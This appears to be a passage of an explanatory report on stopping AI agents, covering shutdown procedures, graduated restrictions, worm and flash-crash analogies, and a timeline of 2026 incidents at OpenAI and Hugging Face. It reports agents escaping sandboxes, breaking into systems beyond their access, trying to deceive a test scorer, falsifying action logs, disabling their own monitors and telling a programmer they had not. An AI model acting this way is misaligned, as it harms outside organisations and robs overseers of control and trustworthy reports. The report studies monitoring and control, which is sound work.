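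Much of the NCSC's other advice helps prevent trouble and also makes an agent easier to stop. The agency recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from any human user's. If the invoice agent shares an employee's login, the company can't revoke the agent's access without locking out the employee, and the log won't show who did what. The NCSC also wants credentials to expire as soon as is practical, and counts keys, grants of access to other accounts and open sessions as part of the "blast radius", the damage an agent could do. It also suggests that a proxy, a program that relays the agent's requests, can add the credentials to them. The agent never holds the key, so the company can end its access by switching off the proxy.

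The NCSC recommends blocking all network connections except those on an approved list, which leaves responders with fewer routes to close. Logs should be tamper-proof where possible, so that investigators can trust them. Organisations may also want to run early trials during office hours, when people are there to watch.

The NCSC doesn't treat shutting a system down as a substitute for safeguards. Responding to the same series of incidents, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said in a statement that relying on detection after an incident would not be enough.

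### The order of a complete stop

For an agent with the connections in the table, a complete stop would go roughly like this:

1. Halt the agent's process, along with any supervisor program that restarts it when it dies.
2. Revoke its credentials, including open sessions and access it has granted to others.
3. Cut its network access and its link to the model. This also blocks tokens that remain valid after revocation, as long as nobody has copied them elsewhere.
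4. Cancel pending work by emptying queues, deleting scheduled tasks and asking outside services to cancel what they have received.
5. Find its descendants, meaning the sub-agents and programs it started, and take each of them through the first four steps.
6. Verify that activity has ceased.
7. Check the effects, and correct or report them before restarting anything.

The sequence puts the fastest steps first, and each removes a way for the agent to undo the later ones. For instance, if responders emptied the payment queue while the agent was still running, it could refill the queue. But responders should change the order when a deadline requires it. If the bank will settle a batch in four minutes, one person should phone the bank at once while another halts the process.

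Responders also need their own access. If only the agent's account can cancel a payment, revoking that account in the second step makes it impossible to cancel the payment in the fourth. Cutting the network could also lock out the staff repairing the damage, unless they have a separate connection.

Checking that nothing is still running after a shutdown takes longer than one might expect. Suppose a surviving sub-agent acts at random times, once an hour on average. The chance that it does nothing for *t* hours is *e*^(−*t*), which is 37 per cent for one hour and 5 per cent for three. A script scheduled for midnight shows no activity in the afternoon. Responders therefore have to read the schedules and lists of running programs as well as watch for activity.

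*Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends testing shutdown in advance with a "stand-down drill". The organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. It has to test the agents as a team, because testing them one at a time may not reveal what they can do together. An agent's reply that it has stopped is weak evidence, since its harness may still be able to use the tools.

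The final step is deciding when the agent can restart. Gulf News recommends deciding before any incident who may stop the system and who may approve a restart, because technical staff know how to disconnect it, but other staff know what the interruption will affect.

### When stopping does harm

Halting an agent between two steps can leave a transaction half done. Suppose the invoice agent orders a payment, but an automatic shutdown halts it before it marks the invoice as paid. When the agent restarts, it sees that the invoice isn't marked as paid and pays it again. Programmers avoid this by giving each payment a unique number, which the bank uses to reject duplicates, but that works only if the agent saved the number before it sent the order.

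Stopping an agent can also prevent a repair. An agent may be coordinating a saga of the kind Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed, in which each step has a compensating step to undo it. If an automatic shutdown halts the agent after the third step, it can't run the compensating steps for the first three. The company needs a separate program that can read the record of completed steps and reverse them.

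Other harm comes from the loss of a service that people depend on. A hospital might use a model to sort 200 waiting scans by urgency for radiologists who read 20 an hour. If the hospital switches the model off and reads the scans in order of arrival, a patient with bleeding in the brain could wait ten hours. Letting the referring doctor mark urgent cases by hand would reduce this danger, but somebody has to set up that fallback in advance.

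Machines controlled by an AI system may still be moving when the system is switched off. If an operator cuts the power to a delivery drone 50 metres up, it hits the ground about three seconds later at more than 110 kilometres an hour, ignoring air resistance. It is better to transfer control from the AI to a simple landing program.

A safe state in these cases has to include the agent's surroundings. For the invoice agent, it could mean that no payment is pending, every payment sent has a ledger entry, and the supplier's record holds the right account number. For the hospital, it means that someone or something else is picking out the urgent scans. For the drone, it means that the drone is on the ground, away from people, with its motors off. The state also has to last. Fukushima's reactors were safe only while they could be cooled, so a definition of safety based only on the position of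 the control rods would have been wrong, because the cores melted with the rods in place.

### Graduated responses

A company can often restrict an agent without shutting it down. From least to most severe, the company can limit how fast the agent acts, make it read-only, isolate it from other systems, or stop it.

| Response | What the agent can still do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
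| Throttle | Everything, more slowly | The same harm at a lower rate |
| Read-only | Read data and draft changes | Misuse or leaking of what it reads |
| Isolate | Work inside its own enclosure | Damage to anything in the enclosure |
| Stop | Nothing | Harm from whatever outlives the process, or from the stop itself |

Milder responses are useful when most alarms are false. Suppose the invoice agent pays one $1,000 invoice a minute, 1 per cent of alarms are real, and a person needs ten minutes to judge each alarm. If the agent keeps running during those ten minutes, a real alarm means $10,000 in fraudulent payments, so the average loss is $100 per alarm. A full stop costs $500 in lost work every time. Making the agent read-only for ten minutes prevents the fraud and, if the alarm is false, delays ten invoices by ten minutes, which costs almost nothing.

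Restricting an agent to read-only access wouldn't help if it is copying customer records to an outsider, since reading the records is part of the harm. Isolating the agent would help, and would also keep its memory intact for investigators. Throttling suits a service that people can't do without even briefly, but it doesn't protect against a single destructive command.

Escalating one measure at a time also uses up the time available to respond. If responders wait five minutes after each of the first three measures to see whether it has worked, the full stop comes fifteen minutes after the first measure. The company should decide beforehand which signs justify going straight to isolation or a full stop.

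The NCSC has a related framework for automated cyber defence, which estimates the risk of each defensive action and identifies the least risky ones to automate. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the lowest-risk tasks often involve advising a person without directly affecting a system. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that more research is needed to prove that a "low risk" action really is low risk. Pressing the emergency shutdown button at Chernobyl would presumably have ranked among the safest actions in the plant, but it contributed to the explosion.

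### Whether an off switch is enough

Sienicki and Sienicki give three reasons why an off switch may be insufficient for advanced AI. The activity may be spread over many machines, organisations and countries, so stopping one part leaves the rest running. People may depend on the system so heavily that they're unwilling to stop it, even if they have the legal right and the physical means to do so. They may also recognise the danger too late. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that shutdown works well for a model on known machines, and that a distributed system isn't necessarily uncontrollable.

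Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that present systems run across so many computers that there is "no single plug to pull". Companies are responding with layered safeguards that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need. OpenAI, which overhauled its procedures after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, says it aims for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases.

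Distribution is partly an engineering problem, and a company can keep it manageable by recording every copy and sub-agent it starts. Dependence is harder to manage because it tends to grow while the system is working well. A hospital that has used a model for ten years may no longer employ anyone who can do the sorting. In May 2026, cyber security agencies from five countries issued joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It tells organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment before gains in efficiency, in a passage quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. For the hospital, that would mean paying people to practise a job the model usually does.

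Late detection sounds like the most damaging of the three reasons, but a late stop may still prevent most of the harm. That depends on how the harm would have grown. Suppose it would continue for ten hours and the stop comes after seven:

| How the harm grows | Share already done at 7 hours | Share a stop can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, at the start | 100% | 0% |
| At a steady rate | 70% | 30% |
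| Doubling every hour | 12.5% | 87.5% |

The last row holds only if the source drives the growth. If other systems have begun to pass the harm on by themselves, stopping the source removes much less of it.

Oil flowed from the Macondo well at a fairly steady rate, so sealing the well on day 10 instead of day 87 would have kept nearly nine-tenths of the oil out of the sea. Earlier sealing would not have saved the 11 workers who died. Sienicki and Sienicki are right that a switch doesn't amount to control, but their argument is not a reason to do without one, or to hesitate to use it because some harm has already happened.

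## Detection and stopping times in the AI agent incidents of 2026

On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. On 19 July, OpenAI received the alert that made it stop its agents, and on 20 July it found out that they were probably the intruders.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They worked in sandboxes, closed environments with no direct connection to the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI timed many of the events to the minute, so we can measure how long it took to notice a sign, decide what to do and stop the agents. (All times are in UTC.)

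### Warnings before the break-in

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble at least three times before the break-in:

| Date | What they saw | What they did | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and unauthorised internet access | Kept running agents | 46 |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | Investigated, and advised that the test need not stop | 14 |
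| 5 July | Agents in control of the internal store that supplied their software | Took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed tests on 7 July | 6 |

Agents gained administrator control of the software store on the evening of 26 June. A monitoring tool raised the alarm the next day, early enough that the responders could have taken a week to decide and still met the response-time condition with a week to spare. But they traced the activity to ExploitGym and let it continue.

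That decision probably looked more reasonable at the time than it does now. The agents were being tested on hacking skill, so their scanning of a network may have looked like a sign that the test was working. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says its incident response leaders were still unaware of the message board in early July, although one team had seen it in May and the June responders had come across it again.

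Stopping the June test alone would not have been enough, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face started later. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, dates the first of their runs to the evening of 7 July. OpenAI had made a real stop two days earlier, when it took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness they had used. But by 00:06 on 8 July agents were on the internet again, through a route OpenAI didn't know existed.

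OpenAI had also wiped the message board, but the research model behind most of the attack had been in training while agents were using the board. Deleting the messages had no effect on what the model had already learned, and on 8 July its agents set up a new board.

The stop on 5 July worked, but the decision to restart the tests undid it. To prevent the break-in, OpenAI would have had to keep the tests off until the sandbox was secure even against an attack through a weakness nobody had found yet. That is much harder than fixing a known fault and could have taken a long time.

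The first harm to outsiders may also predate the break-in. On 26 May, agents found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed and used them to write to the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July intrusion. But if the unauthorised use of a stranger's account counts as harm, harm began before the first of the three warnings led to action.

### Deadlines inside Hugging Face

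At 04:35 on 11 July an agent uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face. Counting from that moment, OpenAI's timeline gives a separate deadline for each harm:

| Event | Time since the upload |
|---|---|
| Internal data leaves Hugging Face | 3 minutes |
| Agents run their own commands on its machines | 11 hours 32 minutes |
| Agents have wide administrative access | About 24 hours |
| Agents copy private source code | 44 hours |

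The wide access came less than 13 hours after the first commands. The last action that Hugging Face could recover from the agents' logs was at 14:14 on 13 July, almost 58 hours after the upload. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the Hugging Face summary that figure comes from.

Nobody could have read an alert and responded within three minutes, so preventing the first leak would have required checking the dataset before Hugging Face's machines processed it. There was more time to prevent the other harms. Stopping the agents ten hours after the upload would have prevented them from running any commands, and stopping them after a day and a half would still have kept the source code private.

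The upload happened on Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that a language model sorts the company's security signals and that a connection between several of them revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the weekend caused some delay, though the disclosure doesn't give the hour of detection.

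Hugging Face cut off the agents' access to its systems without knowing whose agents they were or which model they used. It revoked credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and closed the weaknesses. It also contacted Modal, a cloud provider, to block their access to a customer's environment they had been working from. According to METR, some agents detected that their access had failed and attributed it to maintenance. They were still running, so these measures protected only Hugging Face.

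An earlier, partial stop had happened by accident at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many of the agents ended at the same moment. All eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack were gone by early that day. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process killed them. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents already had working credentials, so losing the coordinators didn't stop them from copying the private source code almost a day later.

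Hugging Face could repair some of the damage, such as by replacing a stolen credential. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and a change that an agent proposed to one of its private code repositories was not merged. But the company could not undo the copying. The agents downloaded four private code repositories, and Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests. They also placed some private data in public datasets, where other people may have been able to copy it.

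### The alert of 19 July

Agents remained active inside OpenAI for six days after Hugging Face cut them off. They had been attacking OpenAI's research systems since 9 July. OpenAI's decisive alert, for unusual use of accounts connected with the software store, came at 12:03 on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later, at 17:37.

The agents used that time to gain more access. By 14:43 they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. At 15:59 they gained full control of an underlying machine, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account. Every hour of delay mattered on 19 July, unlike in June, when the responders had two weeks and the problem was what they decided.

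Some of the agents active that day came from a different research model. They regained administrator access using login material and code that earlier agents had left in the software store. If OpenAI had stopped every earlier agent on 13 July but left the store alone, the material would have survived the shutdown, and another AI system could still have used it.

No monitor linked OpenAI's agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the link was discovered on 20 July. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because an attacker had used them. The name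 of an OpenAI server had also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. If the two companies had compared their evidence on 17 July, they might have stopped the agents before the losses of 19 July.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged OpenAI's monitoring inadequate because it did not alert the researchers running the test. That criticism is fair for 8 to 19 July, but it fits June less well, when an alert did reach people who could have acted on it.

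### Ten days to shut down one family of models

Starting to stop the agents took a few hours, but finding everything that had to stop took much longer:

- On 19 July, responders began ending the active ExploitGym runs.
- On 20 July, they blocked new runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 areas of the software store that agents had used for messages.
- By 23 July, staff reported that all work using the research model's family had shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
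- On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.
- On 29 July, it found and stopped another checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family.

The last checkpoint handled little traffic, which may be why it went unnoticed for six days after the report that everything was off. OpenAI does not connect it with any further harm. If this version had been the one doing the damage, the response time would have been ten days instead of five and a half hours. An emergency stop takes at least as long as finding all the running copies, and OpenAI is now developing tools to find and halt tests by type of work, agent or task.

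### OpenAI's test of its new monitoring

OpenAI has since extended a monitor that reads a model's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before acting. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor detects something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

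Together the two targets allow about an hour, plus the time the pause needs to take effect. On 19 July, an hour after the alert was 13:03, which was 1 hour and 40 minutes before the agents had read the 956 secrets. OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, so staff could have taken twenty times as long as the targets allow and still acted in time.

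An hour between the alert and the pause can still be too long. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days, an average of 163 an hour. At that rate, the agents would take about 160 more actions before the pause, and a single deletion among them could cause all the harm.

The new default may matter more than the speed. In June, the test went on because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to keep it running, and they could hardly have done so after confirming that agents were misusing the software store. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

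The claim about the page is still weak evidence that the monitor will work next time. OpenAI already knew which agents had misbehaved and roughly what they had written. It says it used hindsight to improve how it searches old records for this kind of behaviour. If the live monitor includes those improvements, a test on the same incident could overstate how well it would detect a new one. A better test would use incidents that the monitor's developers had never seen, as Anthropic did with some of Apollo Research's synthetic attacks.

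OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate with the claim. The rate matters because a monitor that paged staff about every agent would have given even earlier warning. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If a monitor wrongly paged staff about one agent in 1,000, then 30,000 agents would produce 30 false pages, and staff would have half an hour to disprove each one.

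A second retrospective test was of "auto-review", in which another model examines risky actions before an agent carries them out. OpenAI already offers auto-review to customers but had not used it in the July tests. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

How good "most" is depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose a break-in takes five dangerous actions and the reviewer misses one in five, independently. The chance that it misses all five is

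0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or about 0.03 per cent. If one flag is enough to end the run, this is excellent protection against a single agent. But about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each tried ten times, two of the 7,000 attempts would be expected to get through. Agents that share what works would do better than that, and so would agents that can simply retry a blocked action. Pausing all of them after the first flag would avoid most of this difficulty.

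The old records also can't show how the agents would have responded to the monitor, because nobody was blocking their actions in this way in July. An agent whose actions were blocked might have given up, or it might have looked for actions that the reviewer would allow.

### What METR's review adds

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, which about 1,200 agents had used. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

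The review gives some indirect support to OpenAI's claim about its chain-of-thought monitor. Agents wrote quite openly about cheating and about tampering with the records of their actions, and they did little to disguise their reasoning, so a monitor that read it would have had plenty to find. METR also thinks OpenAI's usual filters for hacking requests, which were off for the test, would likely have blocked many of the actions.

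Monitors that read only actions may miss what an agent did if the agent falsifies the log. In at least 96 of the records METR reviewed, an agent had made the log show one command while a different one ran. These were small experiments and easy to spot, though METR can't rule out that it missed subtler cases. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. METR and OpenAI may be referring to different logs. If they are referring to the same ones, their statements conflict, and a reviewer that relies on the log has a serious weakness.

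METR did not test OpenAI's new monitor. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, and the compromise of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The only support for the claim of a day's warning is therefore still OpenAI's own statement.

METR was also limited in what it could establish within its remit. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published review, although METR states that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed except where noted. The three reviewers had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave much of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes, and METR says it could not rule out that they had lied. They may also have shared any blind spots the model had during the attack.

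### Incidents after July

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported on 26 September that agents had again left a secure sandbox and that the controls OpenAI had upgraded after July had proved insufficient. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run had contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work with its most capable models.

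The four cases below went wrong at different points:

| Case | First harmful act | Detected | Stopped | Who noticed | What nobody could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's software store | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July | OpenAI | What the research model had learned |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | 13 July | Hugging Face | The copying of private code and data |
| OpenAI's research systems | 9 July | 19 July | From 19 July | OpenAI | The reading of 956 secrets |
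| September training run | 20 September | By 26 September | By 26 September | OpenAI | A message already sent to a chatbot |

Detecting the takeover of the software store took a day, and stopping it took another eight. In OpenAI's research systems, the decisive alert came after ten days, and the first stops followed less than six hours later. A faster monitor would have helped in the research systems but made almost no difference in the software store. The September incident seems to have done much less damage than the July ones. The new controls may be part of the reason, but one incident is too few to tell.

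Many other organisations had to learn of such activity from OpenAI. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving unauthorised activity tied to its agents. Such a warning can prompt an organisation to change its passwords or look for damage, but it comes after the activity.

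The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two internal coding jobs in October in which agents turned off monitoring. On 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system switched off alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had treated an earlier instruction not to send messages on the workplace chat app as permission. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, and told the programmer it had not. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents starting software with the monitoring off.

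OpenAI doesn't yet know whether these agents were overzealous about their instructions or inclined to avoid monitoring. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards before weakening them. Whatever the motive, the 30-minute response targets start only when a monitor detects something, so they never start without a working monitor. As with the broken sensor in Goteti's chemical plant, the system should stop the agent when the monitor stops reporting, and the program that pauses the agent has to be one the agent can't access.

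In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before July, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). If the number is roughly right, it would help explain why an alert on 27 June didn't seem exceptional, and OpenAI would have had far more than three occasions to ask whether its tests should continue.

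## Harm that spreads or is copied after its source is stopped

When Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents in July 2026, it could not get back the private code they had copied, and login material that agents had left inside OpenAI helped others regain access a few days later. Harm can outlast its source by spreading from victim to victim or by persisting in copies that people hold. Responders can end harm that spreads between victims by breaking the chain, even if they never find where it began, but removing copies means reaching everyone who has one.

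### How a self-spreading harm grows

In 2024 the security researchers Cohen, Bitton and Nassi showed in a laboratory that a message to an AI email assistant could make the assistant send the same message on to others. Suppose the fraudster's email to the invoice agent works like this, and each agent that falls for it forwards it to the agents of other companies. If the number of affected agents doubles every *T* hours, a delay of *d* hours multiplies it by

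2^(*d* ÷ *T*).

If the number of affected agents doubles every hour, a three-hour delay multiplies it by eight. Shutting down the original invoice agent at that point removes only one affected agent.

Cleaning up affected agents slows the growth. Let *I* be the number affected, *β* the number of others that each would affect per hour if everyone were vulnerable, *s* the share still vulnerable, and *ρ* the rate at which companies clean agents up. Then

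*dI* ÷ *dt* = (*βs* − *ρ*) × *I*,

and the number falls only if *ρ* is greater than *βs*. Suppose each agent affects two others per hour and nearly all are vulnerable. If companies take an hour on average to clean an agent up, *ρ* is 1 and the number doubles about every 42 minutes. If they take 20 minutes, *ρ* is 3 and the outbreak shrinks. Companies can also block the messages, which lowers *β*, or fix the weakness in agents that have not yet received one, which lowers *s*. If they do nothing, *s* still falls as the email runs out of new victims, but by then it has reached most of them.

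### The Slammer worm, 25 January 2003

The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer without anyone's help, spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. At that rate, a one-minute delay multiplied infections by 2^(60 ÷ 8.5), or about 130. The estimated doubling time has a margin of one second either way, so the factor could be anywhere from about 80 to about 250.

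The worm soon slowed its own spread, because infected machines sent out so much traffic that they clogged the networks. It still infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. The traffic alone put cash machines out of action and led airlines to cancel flights, although the worm carried no instructions to damage anything.

Network staff reacted quickly by human standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking the Slammer worm's traffic. They could do this safely because few important services needed the channel it used. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the blocking relieved congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because it began long after the worm had reached almost every machine it could. The paper also pointed out that a worm that stopped sending traffic after ten minutes could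 have stayed hidden on those machines and done harm later.

Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier. Installing it would have protected a machine no matter how fast anyone reacted that Saturday.

The Code Red worm of 2001 spread much more slowly, with infections doubling about every 37 minutes. They roughly tripled in an hour, so a person who responded within that time could still have prevented many infections.

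### How fast a quarantine must act, and how much of the network it must cover

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated a worm like Code Red to find out what it would take to contain one. Their model had 360,000 vulnerable machines, and each infected machine tried ten random internet addresses a second. They counted the worm as contained if, in 95 of 100 simulated outbreaks, it infected no more than 1 per cent of vulnerable machines within 24 hours.

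Address blacklisting and content filtering are two defences against a computer worm. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, so the list needs a new entry for every infection. Filtering blocks any message that contains the worm's code, so a single description of that code works against every copy, as long as the worm doesn't change it. In a comparison of the two with every network taking part, each infected machine had to be blacklisted within 20 minutes of its infection, while filtering could begin up to two hours after the outbreak started.

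The 20 minutes follows from the growth model. There are 2³² possible addresses (about 4.3 billion), so a machine trying ten a second finds a vulnerable one at a rate of

10 × 360,000 ÷ 2³² ≈ 0.00084 per second,

or one about every 20 minutes. If the blacklist cuts a machine off sooner than that, the machine infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. Slammer's doubling time implies a new victim for each infected machine about every 12 seconds, so a blacklist would have had to react within 12 seconds.

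Faster worms leave little time even for filtering. If a worm tries 100 addresses a second, a filter must react within 18 minutes to hold infections to 10 per cent of vulnerable machines, and a blacklist must react within 3 minutes. At 1,000 addresses a second, the filter must react within about 2 minutes.

In the next simulations, only some networks took part. When 75 per cent of customer networks filtered their own traffic, a Code Red-like worm could still infect more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. The worm infected less than 5 per cent when only the 40 best-connected internet providers filtered all the traffic passing through them. Large providers carry other networks' traffic, so a few of them can block most of the routes between any two machines.

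A fast worm can still spread through a few unblocked routes. The 100 largest providers cover 99.7 per cent of the paths between networks, but however quickly they reacted, a worm that tried 100 addresses a second could infect 18 per cent of machines through the remaining paths.

Moore and colleagues' model uses a 2001 map of the internet and a worm that picks its targets at random, so its percentages don't apply to AI agents, but the advantage of filtering at a hub probably does. If a malicious message spreads between agents by email, a few large email providers could block more copies than thousands of companies each filtering its own email, as long as the providers can recognise the message when an agent rewords it.

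### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The market had been falling all day when a fund manager's program began selling $4.1 billion of E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index. By 2:45 p.m. New York time, few buyers remained.

A fall in prices can spread the way a computer worm does. Many traders place stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a set level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next order.

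CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, reported that the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell widened from its usual quarter of a point to 6.5 points. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades (IFM, 2011). The pause gave buyers time to return and kept stop-loss orders from setting each other off. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose by more than 40 points.

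The pause in E-mini trading worked partly because all the trades went through one exchange, so it stopped them all at once. A computer triggered it, and it lasted only seconds, so a false alarm would have done little harm.

The pause broke the chain of sales even though the original seller had not stopped. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, after the market had begun to rise.

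One event can't prove that prices would have kept falling without the pause, and CME Group has an interest in saying that its safeguard worked. But in slides for a joint meeting, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, also date the rebound to the pause (SEC and CFTC, 2010). FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee later agreed that the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

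### Cancelling trades afterwards

The pause in futures did not stop trading in individual shares, where a second crisis began at about the same time. Shares trade on many exchanges, and in 2010 each had its own rules for slowing trading. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said these differences made the disruption worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. Some shares sold for a penny because automated sell orders were matched with "stub quotes", offers so far from the normal price that nobody expected them to be used.

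The CFTC and SEC's final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), records more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent away from their value moments before. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator cancelled these trades after the market closed.

The exchanges could cancel trades because they had a record of each one, knew which brokers were on each side and had rules that bound them all. The brokers also had three days to hand over the shares and money, so little had to be sent back. A company whose AI agent has paid a thief has none of these advantages. Even exchange members could not always get their trades cancelled. For example, Knight Capital had to keep most of its mistaken trades in 2012.

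Cancelling trades also created losses. If a share worth $40 sold for $15 and the buyer resold it at $38, cancelling the first trade left the buyer owing a share they no longer had. Someone who sold at $17, 57.5 per cent below $40, got no relief. CME Group (2010) asked for uniform standards, set in advance, so that traders would know which trades would stand.

In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that gave shares some of the protection that had helped in futures. Under the rule, described in CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), every US exchange had to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. CME Group has also widened its own pause. The current version, described in its *Velocity Logic*, stops trading in both a futures contract and the options linked to it, so that the selling cannot move to the options.

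### When a halt moves the selling or makes it worse

By 24 August 2015, US exchanges were using a later version of the rule, which paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price stayed at the edge of a moving band for 15 seconds. Prices fell sharply when markets opened that morning, and SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds.

Many of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Normally, if a fund becomes cheaper than its basket, traders buy the fund and sell the shares, which closes the gap. That morning many of the shares had not opened or were paused, so traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth or limit their risk when buying them. Of two large funds that both follow the S&P 500, one fell about 8 per cent at its lowest point and the other about 26 per cent. Although each pause was reasonable for the share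 concerned, together they removed prices that the rest of the market relied on.

How much of the fall the pauses caused is hard to say, since falling prices also caused the pauses. China provides stronger evidence. On 4 January 2016, its stock exchanges began halting trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell 5 per cent and closing for the day when it fell 7 per cent. The index reached both limits that day and again on 7 January. The second time, it reached the 7 per cent limit within about two minutes of the restart, after roughly 15 minutes of actual trading that day. The regulator suspended the system that evening.

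People probably sold early because they feared being locked in, which economists call the magnet effect. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a weakening currency, but the rush to sell between the two limits fits the magnet effect well.

Stopping an AI agent can also shift its work to another agent. If a company stops the invoice agent and a second agent at a branch office automatically takes over its queue, the second agent still pays the thief.

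### Sexualised images made with Grok

Copies can keep causing harm even if they don't multiply. Grok, an AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, can post replies on the social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit any posted picture with Grok, and users began asking it to undress women and children in photographs.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted from 29 December to 8 January. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, an average of 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children. The centre did not have the users' requests, so its total may include images that the people shown had agreed to. The New York Times used a narrower definition and estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

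On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user was a subscriber. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after these restrictions found that it still often made such pictures, even when they told it the person had not consented.

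Even a complete stop on 9 January would not have removed the images Grok had already posted. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the centre's sample were still on X. This figure is rough because it comes from only about 100 images. The centre also found that some images stayed available at their own web addresses after X had removed the posts. Nobody can count the copies that people had saved or sent on.

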